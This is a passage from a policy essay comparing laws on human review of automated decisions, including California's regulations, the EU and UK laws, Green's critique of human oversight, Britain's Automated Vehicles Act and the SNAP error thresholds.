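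The regulations define human involvement much more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If she meets all three conditions, the decision falls outside the rules, even if she accepts every output. This is sensible if the machine is nearly always right. It also means that a regulator needs to examine how she reviews decisions rather than how often she accepts the output.

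Consumers can generally opt out of automated decisions. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who will consider their evidence and can overturn the result. It can also refuse the opt-out for some decisions about hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work, if the technology works for the business's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

That last condition is a weak test of performance. Suppose managers choose a suitable applicant 70% of the time and a hiring tool does so 60% of the time. The business could still argue that the tool works, particularly if its purpose includes saving money, and the regulations don't require it to compare the tool with the managers.

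California has since added a law specifically for employers, the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. It became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025. If an employer relied mainly on an automated system to fire someone, that bill would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other information, such as personnel files or the worker's output. This would have been verification in the strict sense, because the reviewer would have had to look beyond the machine's evidence.

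Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review "if technically feasible". The state has since passed another law, SB 26-189, and a court order limits its enforcement. Until that dispute ends, other states can learn little from Colorado about how well its approach works.

The table compares the main laws, apart from those of Colorado and the No Robo Bosses Act.

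| Law | What triggers it | Automatic or on request | What the reviewer must be able to do | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A serious decision made solely by machine | Usually on request | Not defined in the article | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Automatic oversight, but not of every case | Understand, override and stop the system | Developer sets its own threshold |
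| EU Platform Work Directive | A decision an automated system took or supported | Automatic for suspension and dismissal, otherwise on request | Override without fear of punishment | None |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | On request | Left largely to guidance and regulations | None |
| California's privacy regulations | A serious decision without human involvement | On request | Interpret the output, weigh other information, change the decision | None, though some tools must "work" |

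### Green's objections

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance, and court cases and manuals about American risk scores. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

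Laws that require human review assume people can oversee automated decisions effectively, but the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the disputed cases, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in them. Where the restrictions do apply, adding a token human is often enough to satisfy the letter of the law. Giving officials discretion doesn't solve the problem, since they tend to use it badly. None of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely.

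Green finds that those policies have three ideas in common. Reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it, and should weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on it. American judges have long had the freedom to disagree. Green considers each idea either unlikely to help or very hard to achieve.

His other criticism is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score in sentencing, acknowledging that the tool was imperfect but relying on judges to use their discretion. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, said their child-welfare score would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgment. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who failed to catch it.

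Allegheny's claim had some basis, because its screeners did tend to depart from the score when it was wrong. But screeners who are willing to disagree with a score can still be wrong when they do.

Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would have to justify both in writing before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. It would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and improves human decisions, and that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a reviewer. It would publish its justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

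This would have helped in Michigan. The agency would have had to show that its examiners could correct the computer's findings, which they couldn't do while they had to apply the same rules as the computer. Even a small trial, in which staff phoned a few hundred claimants before accusing them, would probably have exposed the problem.

The proposal is weaker on what counts as enough evidence. Suppose a trial shows that reviewers catch 40% of a machine's errors and override 2% of its correct decisions. Whether they help depends on how often the machine errs. Deciding whether they help enough also requires a judgment about how much worse one error is than another. The public is entitled to a say in that judgment, but a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall on a minority, so courts would still have to protect the people who were outvoted.

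### Why keep a duty to review?

Much of the evidence against human oversight concerns people who monitor a machine rather than people who hear complaints. Green argues that reviews on request are also unlikely to improve decisions, because people are bad at judging algorithms. That seems too pessimistic when the reviewer is judging new evidence, such as a letter from a school, rather than the algorithm.

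Green also objects that reviews on request put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know how to use their right to a review. This objection is much stronger, but it is a reason to make more reviews automatic, as the Platform Work Directive does, rather than to remove the duty to provide reviews.

A duty to review also works when nobody knows the error rate. A worker who has lost her account on a platform can enforce her right to review without proving anything about the platform's other decisions. Enforcing a limit on errors requires data that usually only the organisation has. Even with a full audit, a small lender may have refused too few people for anyone to estimate its error rate reliably.

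Some of the reasons for human review, such as mercy and the wish to be heard, don't depend on accuracy. Huq and Coglianese doubt that these reasons justify a general right to a human decision, but a right to ask for a review afterwards is much less burdensome. An organisation that has to answer complaints must also keep some people who understand the work, and it will need them if it ever has to switch the machine off.

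None of this helps a reviewer who has two minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides. The best reply to Green is therefore to write better duties, and the newer laws partly do this. Training, authority, access to other evidence and protection from punishment each appear in at least one of them. Most still don't require anyone to measure whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they cause, which Green asked for in 2022.

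### Laws that set a standard of performance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. The Act requires the government to write safety principles instead of requiring a supervisor. These principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads that are safer overall than they would otherwise be.

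This is a version of the better-than-human standard, although a machine could pass by equaling a good driver. It is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from ordinary driving law, where someone commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts can apply that test to one bad turn, but applying it to a fleet is harder because it requires a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, which is difficult to calculate.

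The choice of baseline could change the result greatly. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 82% reduction shrinks to 64%. If they have a tenth as many, Waymo's cars would have 80% more injury crashes than careful drivers. The second assumption probably far overstates how safe careful drivers are, but the Act doesn't set a number that would rule it out.

Under the Act, some vehicles will still have a "user-in-charge", who must take over when the vehicle signals and must be given enough time to prepare. While the vehicle drives itself, this person is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. This avoids unfairly blaming them for errors they had no legal duty to watch for. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and can suspend an authorisation. Ministers plan to bring the whole system into operation in the second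 half of 2027.

Other rules do set a number, such as Utah's pass marks for Legion and the 6% error rate at which American states will have to start paying part of SNAP food benefits. The SNAP threshold applies whether a machine or an official made the mistakes, which is a good feature because a wrong benefit affects a family the same way in either case.

The SNAP rule also shows the main danger of such standards. Its error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to families who receive benefits, but not wrongful refusals, which officials track separately. Suppose a state makes mistakes worth 7% of spending, mostly for families whose earnings go up and down. If it wrongly refuses many of those families, its measured error rate will fall, and it could escape the charge while doing more harm. Any performance standard for benefits would need a separate limit on wrongful refusals.

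### Matching the law to the decision

A performance standard suits driving because good and bad results soon become visible and a person usually has no time to review each action. A right to contest a turn would not help a pedestrian the car has already hit. Reading medical scans is partly similar, since a biopsy or a later tumour can reveal a mistake, but a patient has time for a second opinion and should be able to get one.

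People who are refused a loan or benefit often know something that the machine doesn't, and a reviewer can still reverse the decision, so a duty to review these refusals makes sense even when the machine is accurate. But a right to review that people must claim doesn't help those who don't ask for it, so large organisations should also have to check a random sample of refusals and publish how many were wrong. An agency could be held to a maximum rate of wrongful refusals and still owe each claimant a hearing.

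The platform workers' rule is the better model for decisions to dismiss a worker, accuse someone of fraud or withdraw a family's income. These decisions are few compared with everything else a machine does, and someone can lose their home if a human reviews the decision only after a complaint. The law should also require the human to check evidence beyond the machine's output, as California's vetoed bill would have done.

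None of these models fits bail well, though Green's approach fits best. A simple error limit would be hard to enforce because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Laws nearly everywhere already require that judges be allowed to override the score, with mixed results. Under Green's approach, a court could run a trial like the one in Wisconsin before adopting a risk score, publish how the score changes judges' decisions, and let the public debate how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime.
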